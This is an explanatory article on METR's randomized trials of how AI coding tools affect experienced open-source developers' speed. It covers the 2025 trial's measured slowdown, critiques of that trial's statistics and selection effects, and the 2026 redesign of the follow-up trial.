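# METR's redesign of its developer productivity study after AI adoption skewed the sample

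## How AI's effect on programmers was measured before 2025

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, announced on 24 February that it was redesigning its experiment on how AI tools affect the speed of software developers. It said its newest data were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers would not join a study that made them do part of their work without AI.

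METR is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It says that it studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether the companies building them are on track to lose control of them. It relies mostly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Most of its research has measured what AI systems can do on a computer by themselves, but it has also timed human programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the recruitment notice for the first of these trials, in which METR explained that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research and development and so start a feedback loop. AI companies build models largely by writing software. If a model makes their programmers faster, the next model arrives sooner, and that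 one may make them faster again. METR worries that events could then move too quickly for people to respond once a danger is obvious.

Open-source developers are a fairly loose stand-in for the engineers at AI companies. The notice listed relevance to AI research among the "nice-to-haves" for a participant's project.

### What a randomized trial can establish

Comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't is an obvious but unreliable way to measure whether AI speeds them up, because the two groups differ in other ways. Users may be keener or more skilled, or have easier work. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with bookshelves. People who own more of them have less gum disease, because richer and better-educated people tend to have both more books and better dental care.

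Measuring AI's effect on a programmer's speed means comparing how long a task takes with AI and how long the same task would have taken without it. Nobody can observe both, since a programmer who has solved a problem once cannot solve it afresh. A randomized trial instead compares average times between two groups. Chance decides which people or tasks get AI, regardless of how hard the task is or how good the programmer is. Over many random assignments, the two groups become alike in everything except the use of AI, so a difference in average time must come from AI or from luck. Luck matters more in small trials. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* explains that chance can still leave randomized groups badly unbalanced, and that enlarging them makes this as unlikely as one likes.

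In its first two trials, METR randomly assigned each task to one of two conditions, so every developer could expect to work under both. Developers could choose whether to use AI on "AI-allowed" tasks but could not use it on "AI-disallowed" tasks.

Chance affects any estimate, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval around it. If they repeated the study many times on new random samples from the same population, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect, according to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. Many people read a single interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true effect, which is strictly a mistake because the 95% describes the method. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review,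 reports such misreadings even among experienced, well-educated people.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Random assignment does not prevent these effects, because it applies only to those already in the study. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half of all programmers and does nothing for the rest, and the first half refuse to take part. A flawless trial of the others would find no effect, possibly with a very narrow interval. Losses after assignment cause a different problem, because if people abandon hard tasks more often in one condition than in the other, the two groups are no longer alike and the comparison between them is biased.

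Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus one. The change is negative if AI made the work faster and positive if AI made it slower. The equivalent speed multiplier is one divided by the sum of one and the change, so a change of −50% gives 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2x. Percentages can be confusing here because a programmer who needs 50% less time is working 100% faster, but papers in this field often use "faster" to mean a cut in time.

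### Assistants, agents and pull requests

A repository holds a software project's code and related files. An open-source project is one whose code anybody may read and reuse. An issue describes something that needs doing in a repository, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which another contributor usually reviews before it becomes part of the project.

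The trials that preceded METR's study tested coding assistants, which suggest code, often a few lines at a time, for a programmer to accept or reject. A coding agent takes an instruction and works through it with little supervision: it searches the repository, edits files, runs commands, tests its code and tries again. METR observed growing use of agents such as Claude Code and Codex among open-source developers during 2025.

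### Three trials, 2022 to 2024

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported what they believed was the first controlled experiment on AI tools in professional software development. They tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that GitHub was about to release to the public. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and asked them all to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read a page request, supplied as a line of text, and return the correct reply, but it did not have to handle real network traffic. The job was done when the program passed twelve automatic tests, which participants could read beforehand. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

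Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. This 55.8% reduction in time, a speedup of about 2.26x, is the source of the often-repeated claim that Copilot makes programmers "56% faster". The 95% confidence interval ran from a 21% reduction to an 89% reduction, or from about 1.3x to about 9x, so the experiment gave good evidence that Copilot helped on this task but little evidence of how much. The averages include only the 35 people in each group who completed the task and the survey, out of 45 with Copilot and 50 without. If the missing people were mostly the ones who were struggling, the comparison slightly understates Copilot's effect. Both groups underestimated the effect, guessing on average that Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity by 35%.

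In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) started from the web-server task and looked for one closer to a day's work at Google, their employer. In the summer of 2024 they gave 96 of Google's full-time engineers ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and asked them to build a service that would record messages from a fictitious product in the company's storage system. Half the engineers had three of Google's internal AI features switched on, and the other half switched them off. The first feature completed code as the engineers typed, the second adjusted code they pasted in, and the third wrote code from a request in plain English.

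Engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes, compared with 114 for those without it, a raw reduction of about 16%. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and how often people already used AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated a reduction of about 21%, or a 1.27x speedup. People quote the adjusted figure, but only the raw difference was statistically significant. The interval for the adjusted estimate ran from roughly 40% less time to 3% more. Paradis and colleagues acknowledged the risk of bias in evaluating their own team's tools. They thought their result differed from the Copilot one mostly because of the participants, since Upwork freelancers vary more in experience than Google engineers do.

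*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments that, unlike the previous two, followed developers doing their usual jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the experiments between September 2022 and December 2023. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random subset of developers access to Copilot, while the manufacturer gave all of its developers access in a random order over several weeks. The analysis covers 4,867 developers and measures how many pull requests each completed per week.

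Many developers who were given access did not use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks, and the share rose above 40% only after reminder emails five months later. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who lacked it would therefore understate the effect of using the tool. Cui and colleagues correct for this by dividing the difference in output by the difference in uptake. If access raised a group's average output by 4%, and two in five of its members used the tool because they had access, the implied gain among those users would be 10%. The method keeps the benefit of random assignment, but its estimate applies to people who adopt the tool because they are offered access, and they may gain more or less from it than others would.

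By this measure, Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. If pull request size and hours worked did not change, 26% more output would mean about 21% less time per pull request, close to the Google figure. The agreement is weaker for individual companies, with estimates of 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, of which only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, published in *Management Science*, cautions in its abstract that results vary across the experiments. Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative and extremely noisy, and including it lowers the combined increase in pull requests to about 21%.

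Microsoft's experiment ended early. By April 2023, developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for Copilot, and the company gave them access. This kind of experiment needs some participants to go without the tool until the end, which was already hard to arrange when the tool was an autocomplete.

### Toy tasks and elastic counts

METR designed its first trial to address two weaknesses in this literature. The first is the use of artificial tasks. Giving everyone the same task makes completion times easy to compare, but the task has to be short, self-contained and understandable to someone who has never seen the project. Much professional programming takes place in large existing codebases, whose conventions and history the programmer has learned over years. Becker and colleagues add that a basic web server probably resembles much of the code the models were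 trained on, which gives the AI an advantage it would not have on more obscure work. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied collaboration on large projects or examined code quality.

The Google task was much more realistic, but the engineers were still new to the code. An engineer who already knows the code has less to gain from a tool that finds and explains it.

Field experiments are more realistic, but researchers still have to measure output by counting something. Lines of code, saved changes and pull requests can all rise without any more work getting done. An AI may write forty lines where a person would write twenty, and a developer using an assistant may split one large pull request into three small ones. Cui and colleagues defend counting pull requests by arguing that their size is likely to stay fairly stable within a company, because company norms shape it.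 That is reasonable for 2022 and 2023, when the tool mostly completed lines, but weaker for any tool that changes how people divide up their work, since the norms formed before the tool arrived.

Their secondary measures show how much the result can depend on what is counted. Among developers who adopted Copilot, commits (the smaller saved changes that make up a pull request) rose by about 14%, which was not statistically significant, while builds (attempts to compile the code into a working program) rose by 38%. Cui and colleagues point out that the extra builds might be trial and error, with developers accepting a suggestion and compiling to see whether it works. Consistent with this, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17% at Accenture. At Microsoft that share barely changed, and reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests than before, so Copilot does not seem to have added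 a lot of bad code to the company's repositories.

In METR's first trial, counting lines of code would have suggested that AI made developers more productive, even though tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Developers wrote 47% more code on AI-allowed tasks, relative to how long they had expected each task to take without AI. That increase was not statistically significant, and some of the extra code may have been useful extra work.

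Becker and colleagues took real issues from the developers' own projects, wrote each one down before randomly assigning whether AI could be used on it, and measured the hours it took. Writing a longer program or opening an additional pull request does not count as higher productivity, because the task is the same with or without AI. However, a loosely worded issue can still grow once work on it begins. The method also depends on developers who will accept working without AI on about half of the issues they submit.

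## The first trial, February to June 2025

METR wanted developers who knew their software unusually well, so it approached active contributors to popular open-source projects. Of the 51 who filled in an interest form, METR selected about 20 with a long record on their project, and 16 supplied the data. Becker and colleagues left out two developers whose projects had paused work indefinitely, and another who had cheated extensively in the first batch of tasks.

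The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

### From a list of issues to a completion time

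METR asked each developer to list at least ten issues to work on, and to split up anything likely to take more than two hours. The developer described each task and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the task would be AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. METR had used a different randomization method for 25 early tasks, but leaving them out changes the result by only one percentage point.

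Developers could use any AI tool on AI-allowed tasks. On AI-disallowed tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model, but they could use search engines, even though some of these use AI internally.

METR offered everyone Cursor Pro, a code editor very similar to the widely used VS Code, with a chat window and a coding agent added. On a half-hour call, each developer had to show they could get the agent to change a file in their own project, then accept the change and undo it. Developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models were among the best available in February and March 2025, when developers did most of the work.

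Developers did their tasks in whatever order they preferred and usually recorded their screens. After finishing a task, they submitted a pull request and made any changes the reviewer wanted. They then reported how long they had worked before the review and how long after it. Only active work counted, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the trial, Becker and colleagues filled in the average post-review time for the same condition.

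Developers' self-reported times gave nearly the same result as the recordings. On the tasks where METR could compare the two, AI-allowed tasks took 24% longer by self-report and 25% longer by recording length.

Hourly pay rewards slow work both with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if developers dawdled more when they had AI. METR considered paying a bonus for each completed task instead, but feared that developers would split their work into smaller tasks or lower their standards.

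### How a 34% gap became 19%

Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed, at an average of two hours each. In the raw data, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. Becker and colleagues report 19%, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed tasks. They made the forecasts before each task was randomly assigned, so the assignment could not have influenced them.

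An imbalance of that size is unremarkable. Chance alone would produce one at least as large more than a quarter of the time. But a simple comparison of averages treats the extra difficulty as if AI had caused it. To remove it, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log(F) + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI equals 1 if the task was AI-allowed and 0 if it was AI-disallowed. α is a constant that sets the baseline. δ describes how actual times scale with the forecasts. If δ is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long on average, and if δ is smaller, it takes less than twice as long. ε is the remaining variation, from causes such as an unexpected bug, a bad forecast or a tired programmer.

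Finally, β measures the difference in the logarithm of completion time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so raising e to the power β gives the ratio of the two times, and subtracting one gives the proportional change in completion time. A 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 is about 1.19. If tasks with a certain forecast take 100 minutes on average without AI, similar tasks with AI allowed take about 119.

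The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.02 to 0.33. Converting each end the same way gives the interval METR (2026) quotes for the trial, +2% to +39%.

Task difficulty could explain roughly 11 of the other 15 percentage points. The forecasts for the AI-allowed tasks were about 9% longer. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, adjusting for this means dividing 1.34 by 1.09, which gives about 1.23 and lowers the slowdown from 34% to around 23%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the use of logarithms, which keep a few very long tasks from dominating the average.

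Converting β to a ratio of average times requires assuming that ε varies in the same way in both conditions. If AI made work more erratic, with most tasks going normally and a few taking far longer, average time would rise by more than β implies.

Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown in most of the alternative calculations they tried. When they assumed that every unreviewed AI-disallowed task would have needed another hour of work after review and every unreviewed AI-allowed task none, the slowdown was 14%. The opposite assumption raised it to 23%. The interval around the estimate became somewhat wider when they repeatedly resampled developers, and then tasks within each developer, to account for the 246 tasks coming from only 16 people. The original interval had a lower end of +2%, so a small widening would be enough for it to reach zero.

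*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* (2026), an outside analysis, treated the trial as one of many that researchers might have run with other developers and projects. A single trial cannot show how much such trials would differ, so the analysis used estimates of that variation from collections of medical and economic trials, and also tried a deliberately vague assumption. Depending on the choice, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, and large effects in either direction remained plausible. The estimate for METR's own trial hardly changed. The analysis is a reasonable warning against generalizing from one trial, although most of the uncertainty it adds comes from studies of quite different subjects.

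### What people expected

Developers forecast that AI would reduce their completion time by 24%. After the trial, in which they worked both with and without AI for weeks, they estimated that it had reduced their completion time by 20%.

Experts' predictions were further off. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, including how much experience the developers had with AI tools, and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction and the machine learning experts 38%.

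| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on completion times, but they had a decent idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times in each condition. They also had some idea of where AI would be most useful. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast benefit shrank.

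METR was more confident in this gap between belief and measurement than in the slowdown itself. In a note on how it had presented the findings, METR (2025) pointed out that the top of the slowdown's interval, with speedups plotted as positive, was close to zero but far from the speedups developers and experts had predicted. It also thought the gap was more likely than the slowdown to appear in other settings. For this reason, METR considered leading with "Developers Overestimate Speedup".

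METR led with the slowdown anyway. It was confident that it had measured a real effect in this group, though the effect was hard to reconcile with its earlier research, which had found that AI agents could complete software tasks that take people an hour or two. Playing down the result because METR hadn't expected it would have been misleading if its expectations were wrong.

### Why AI might have slowed these developers down

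Developers were slower when AI was allowed, even though they could ignore it whenever it was unhelpful. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed, six probably did not, and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. They warn that these judgments are speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to test so many explanations separately.

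Over-optimism is the most direct explanation for why developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down, because people will keep using a tool they believe is saving them time. The evidence is that developers expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had.

The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they had usually spent some time requesting, reading and testing the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve an issue before discarding the changes and doing the work by hand. All of the developers reported modifying code the AI had written, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

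The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. METR had people label what developers were doing, in steps of about ten seconds, and used 84 hours of the labelled video. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked the results, and were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

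A third likely cause of the slowdown is that the developers already knew the code well. In the second half of the trial, METR asked them to rate their experience with each kind of task and how much they would need to look things up. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they had a lot of experience and needed little documentation. Developers' comments fit this pattern. One was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time and thought AI had saved three hours, while another said an agent could not outdo the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of a project.

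The remaining likely causes are the projects' size and their reliance on unwritten knowledge. Developers described AI making unrelated changes elsewhere in a large codebase, or editing the wrong place, as a new contributor might. It lacked the information that an odd-looking line had to stay because an older program relied on it. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is mostly developers' accounts and the fact that earlier trials that found gains had often used small, new pieces of code.

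Several of the explanations with unclear evidence concern the experiment rather than the AI. Some developers said that taking part had led them to use AI more than was sensible, but they were slowed down about as much as those who reported using it normally. AI may have tempted developers to do more than the issue required, but those who noticed this had a smaller slowdown than the rest. Developers may also have submitted worse code when using AI and had to repair it later. Work after review averaged 15 minutes on AI-allowed tasks and 9 on AI-disallowed ones, but the six-minute difference was not statistically significant and is a small part of a two-hour task.

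Developers may also have been willing to work a little more slowly if the work was easier. Some found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. But a preference for easier work would not explain why they thought AI made them faster.

METR had better grounds for dismissing the six explanations it considered unlikely. Developers who used much the same editor in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI allowed, which is evidence against the idea that the slowdown came only from unfamiliarity with Cursor. Cheating was rare, with 3 cases in 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed tasks. Developers used AI in about 84% of the labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks, so they had not neglected it.

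### What METR did not conclude

Becker and colleagues caution that the trial does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since these 16 were not typical. They also do not rule out large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, gains from better ways of using the same models, or gains in other kinds of work. Individual estimates in the trial differed a lot. Twelve developers were slower with AI allowed, and four were faster.

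METR expected the result to become outdated, since later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. When ten of those developers returned for the second trial, METR estimated that AI cut their time by 18%, though the data were unreliable.

In a follow-up that helps reconcile the slowdown with the models' strong benchmark results, METR ran an AI agent by itself on a small set of the trial's tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Benchmarks that rely on automatic tests would count much of that code as a success, but a maintainer of a mature project would still have to write the missing documentation, add tests and fix the style, the kind of cleanup that took time in the trial.

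### Ben Recht's objections

METR published the result on 10 July 2025. The next day, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) argued in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the design could not support a precise estimate.

Recht disliked calling the study a randomized controlled trial because all 16 developers worked in both conditions, with no separate control group. This is partly a matter of vocabulary, since METR randomized tasks rather than people, and the tasks where AI was not allowed are the control group. The design also has the advantage of comparing developers with themselves.

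The more serious problem is that tasks can affect each other, whereas the standard analysis assumes that a task's completion time depends only on whether AI was allowed for that task. A developer who has used Cursor on eight tasks may be quicker on the ninth, and one who has done three tasks that day may be tired by the fourth. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they tended to do the AI-disallowed tasks first, while they were fresh, the AI-allowed tasks would take longer even if AI helped.

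Becker and colleagues had raised the problem of task order themselves. No developer reported ordering tasks this way, but the researchers could not see everyone's full working day and did not rule it out. They had better evidence on learning, because the slowdown stayed about the same when they excluded up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks.

Recht also objected that the equation has a single β, as if AI changed everybody's speed by the same percentage. The effect plainly varied, so 19% is a poor prediction for any particular developer. But random assignment still lets β serve as a rough average across tasks.

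Recht would have preferred METR to report only the average times and their spread, and to release the data so others could run their own checks. The plain averages would have made AI look worse, with a slowdown of 34%. METR did release the data, and its *Progress Report* links to the data and the analysis code and mentions a statistical replication by an economist. Despite his criticism, Recht thought METR's analysis was no better or worse than most quantitative social science, and he agreed that people are far too optimistic about how much time AI will save them.

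### Did the developers know how to use the tools?

Many readers suspected that the developers were simply new to the tools. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suggested on 12 July that AI-assisted programming has a steep learning curve and that METR had mostly measured people who were just starting to learn it. He pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who had been faster with AI.

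That example later became much weaker evidence, because a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI. Two people are too few to settle the question either way, but Becker and colleagues report that adding the second developer's tasks to the most experienced group changes its estimated speedup from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

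Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, had already answered Willison on other grounds. In a reply that Willison reproduces, Rush noted that some earlier trials had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools than METR's developers had, so inexperience does not explain why METR's result was different. Before the result was known, most outside reviewers who raised concerns about experience were concerned only about prompting, which nearly all of the developers had done plenty of. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, and that the trial provided little evidence on that question.

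Rush also said that developers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, a problem that more training would not remove. Their measured speedup would then rise because they took longer on AI-disallowed tasks, even if they were no faster on AI-allowed ones.

The participants disagreed about the importance of experience. Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, had hardly used coding agents before the trial but thought they were easy to learn. Denicola thought the trouble was that the agent kept ignoring the project's conventions, despite many examples in neighbouring files, and tended to implement web standards from an outdated memory of them instead of following the current text. Such mistakes matter little in a throwaway project, but they make constant checking necessary in a codebase of a million lines. Denicola expected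 more from running several agents at once on different tasks, which the work on jsdom had not involved.

Quentin Anthony, one of the four developers who were faster, cut completion time by 38%. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that Anthony attributed the others' slowdown to treating language models "more like a magic bullet" than like tools, rather than to a lack of skill. Knowing when to stop prompting may be a skill or a matter of temperament, but half an hour of training in how to accept and undo changes would not teach it.

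### Early signs of selection

Developers had agreed to finish every task, whether or not the random assignment allowed AI, and they mostly did. Three developers left 7 AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, and four left 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Becker and colleagues found a 21% slowdown among the developers who finished all their tasks, so the unfinished tasks do not explain the result.

Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because a task had turned out to be too hard and next most often because it was no longer relevant. They told METR that whether AI was allowed on a task had not influenced these decisions. METR reviewed the tasks and found no sign that it had. The completed tasks split unevenly between AI allowed and AI not allowed, 136 to 110, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

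Selection before random assignment is harder to detect because tasks that developers never submit don't appear in the data. Ruben Bloom, who took part as a developer of the website LessWrong, later described holding back some important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended tasks also stayed off the list because they were hard to write up as neat issues, even though AI might have helped more with them.

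If others did the same, the trial missed some of the tasks on which AI was most useful. Becker and colleagues knew that the tasks came from the smaller end of the developers' usual work and were probably better defined than average. They could not tell which way this would push the result, since a clear, self-contained task is easier for both an AI and an expert. Bloom's account is more worrying because leaving out tasks for which a developer wanted AI would tend to make AI look less useful than it was.

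In an appendix, Becker and colleagues warn that developers who rely heavily on AI may be less willing to join a trial that takes it away for half of their tasks. Those who do join may therefore use it less effectively. METR may have recognized this risk only after publishing. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes an earlier abstract that mentions 20 possible explanations instead of 21, so METR added one later, possibly this one.

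Nobody raised the concern while METR was recruiting, and Becker and colleagues list it among the explanations whose effect is unclear. After the trial, according to a footnote, one developer said they were unlikely to take part in another because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their work.

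## The second trial, from August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how AI's effect on developers was changing. Some participants in the first trial already thought its result was going out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Ruben Bloom could accept having been slowed down by AI a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that the newest models would have the same effect. Bloom thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later and hoped METR would have published a follow-up by then.

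The new trial kept the central design of the first. Developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects and estimated how long each would take, and METR then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task.

In its progress report for autumn 2025, METR called the study a "replication and extension". By then, about 40 developers had completed around 300 tasks, more than the 246 in the first trial. When METR announced the redesign in February 2026, it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers across 143 repositories.

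### New people, projects and tools

Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some smaller, newer and less mature. The developers had a median of ten years' experience. But they worked on 143 repositories, about two and a half per person, so many of them probably knew some of their code less well than the first group, who had spent an average of five years on one project.

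The newer projects were useful to add because METR had concluded that large, mature codebases probably contributed to the first trial's slowdown. They also matter for METR's interest in AI companies. In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, a workshop held during the second trial, Becker (2025) suggested that the large systems these companies use to run their models may resemble mature open-source projects more than their researchers' scrappy experiment scripts do.

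Becker also described an unpublished test on brand-new projects. At a hackathon with more than 100 coders, METR randomly assigned half of the teams to use AI, and judges scored what each team built. Teams with AI ranked about four percentile points higher after adjustments, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Becker warned against drawing any conclusion from such noisy data. At most, the test is a reason not to assume that AI helps a lot on every new project.

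METR paid the developers in the second trial $50 an hour, down from $150. It believes the lower rate made people less willing to let random assignment decide whether they could use AI.

Developers had mostly used Cursor in the first trial, but more of them were now using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer can give an agent one task and work on another while it runs. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Becker said that developers now commonly worked this way but had hardly done so in March 2025.

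The models also improved during the trial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Becker told Latent Space that some very talented engineers had gone from being picky about using AI for coding to writing practically no code themselves. More than half of the trial's tasks came in after the autumn progress report. The trial's estimates therefore average several months of changing tools and may understate what the latest tools could do by the end.

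### The raw results

| | Change in completion time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither group's result is good evidence by itself that AI changed how fast people worked, or that it had no effect. For the returning developers, the data are compatible with anything from a 38% cut in time, or a speed multiplier of about 1.6x, to a 9% increase. The interval for the new developers is narrower, presumably because there were more of them and they did more tasks. If chance were the only source of error, a cut of much more than 15% would be unlikely for this group. But METR thinks a bigger problem is that some developers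 stayed out of the trial and some who joined withheld part of their work.

The new developers appear to have gained less than the returning ones, but the difference could easily be chance. Its standard error, the amount chance would typically move the estimate, is about as large as the difference. The first trial's explanations would suggest the opposite result, because if AI struggles with large, mature codebases, developers with smaller and newer ones should benefit more. METR's announcement doesn't test this directly, since it gives no separate estimates for small or new repositories.

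The estimate for returning developers went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, mistakenly calls the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged" and says the effect was much weaker among new recruits. The mistake may have arisen because the two numbers differ little except in sign. METR's wording adds to the confusion by reporting "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown.

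METR described its raw results as "some evidence for speedup". It was more confident in its next progress report, where it said the new data suggested that recent models were causing "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't support that claim, but METR also relied on conversations with the developers and on its view that the trial had probably missed the work where AI helped most.

### Why this is not a clean before-and-after

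The two trials' results differ by 37 percentage points, but this does not by itself show that AI's effect improved by that much in under a year. Chance alone is not a very good explanation for a difference that large. On the logarithmic scale METR used for the first trial, the two estimates are about 0.17 and −0.20, a difference of 0.37 with a standard error of roughly 0.16 if they are independent. The evidence that the two results differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI sped up the returning developers at all.

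But the +19% is for all 16 original developers, while the −18% is for the ten who came back. AI's effect varied from person to person in the first trial, so the ten may not have started at +19%. If they had averaged a 10% slowdown and the other six about 34%, the average for all 16 would still be 19%, but the improvement among those who returned would be 28 points. If AI had instead slowed the ten more than the other six, their improvement would be more than 37 points.

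METR's announcement gives no first-trial estimate for these ten developers alone. It might be possible to calculate one from the data METR has released for both trials, but the confidence interval would be wide because ten developers would have contributed only about 150 of the first trial's tasks.

The ten developers who returned were not a random selection of the original 16. They had agreed to work without AI on about half of their tasks again, for a third of the previous pay. If AI helped the developers who stayed away most, the returning group's estimate understates the benefit for all 16.

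Even with the same people in both trials, better models would be only one possible cause of the change. The returning developers had more practice with AI by the second trial, used different tools and submitted different tasks. Becker doubted that inexperience had caused much of the original slowdown, partly because the screen recordings showed people prompting sensibly, often better than Becker did. But Becker acknowledged that the models were improving while developers became more familiar with them, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

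Some people following the research had anticipated the problem. *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers* (2025) was a small play-money prediction market on the second trial's result. When a commenter pointed out that the participants would be different, the market's creator agreed to use the result for a subset similar to the original group if METR was comfortable making the comparison. In one surviving snapshot, bettors put the chance of a speedup at about 50%.

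### An outside reanalysis

AI may help much more with some tasks than with others, and the more its effect varies, the more leaving out certain tasks could change the average result. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for this variation in the data METR had released. TFD, a pseudonymous writer, posted the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 March.

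TFD first fitted the same kind of equation as in the first trial and found a 6% cut in time for all the developers together, but did not calculate a confidence interval. Combining METR's two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, also gives a cut of about 6%. The interval for this pooled result runs from roughly 16% less time to 5% more, so it includes zero as well.

TFD then separated the tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. Call this variable L, equal to 1 for those tasks and 0 for the rest. Adding it to the first trial's equation gives:

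log T = α + β·AI + γ·L + θ·(AI × L) + δ·log(F) + ε

As before, T is the time taken and F is the forecast without AI. The new term γ allows tasks with a large forecast saving to take more or less time whether or not AI is allowed. The key term, θ, measures how much AI's effect differs on those tasks. TFD estimated that AI cut the time taken by 12% on those tasks, where its effect is β + θ, and by 5% on the others, where its effect is β alone.

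The evidence for a difference between the two subsets is very weak. The pooled estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The margin for a comparison between two halves of the data is about twice as large, and an uneven split makes it larger still, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven points. The direction of the difference is plausible, though, and it agrees with the first trial, where the slowdown disappeared on tasks for which developers had forecast the largest benefit.

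TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying alternatives. Using the forecast saving in minutes directly gave odd results, and higher thresholds tended to produce bigger differences, which were desirable for a later calculation about selection. TFD discloses this, but choosing a threshold that way exaggerates the difference.

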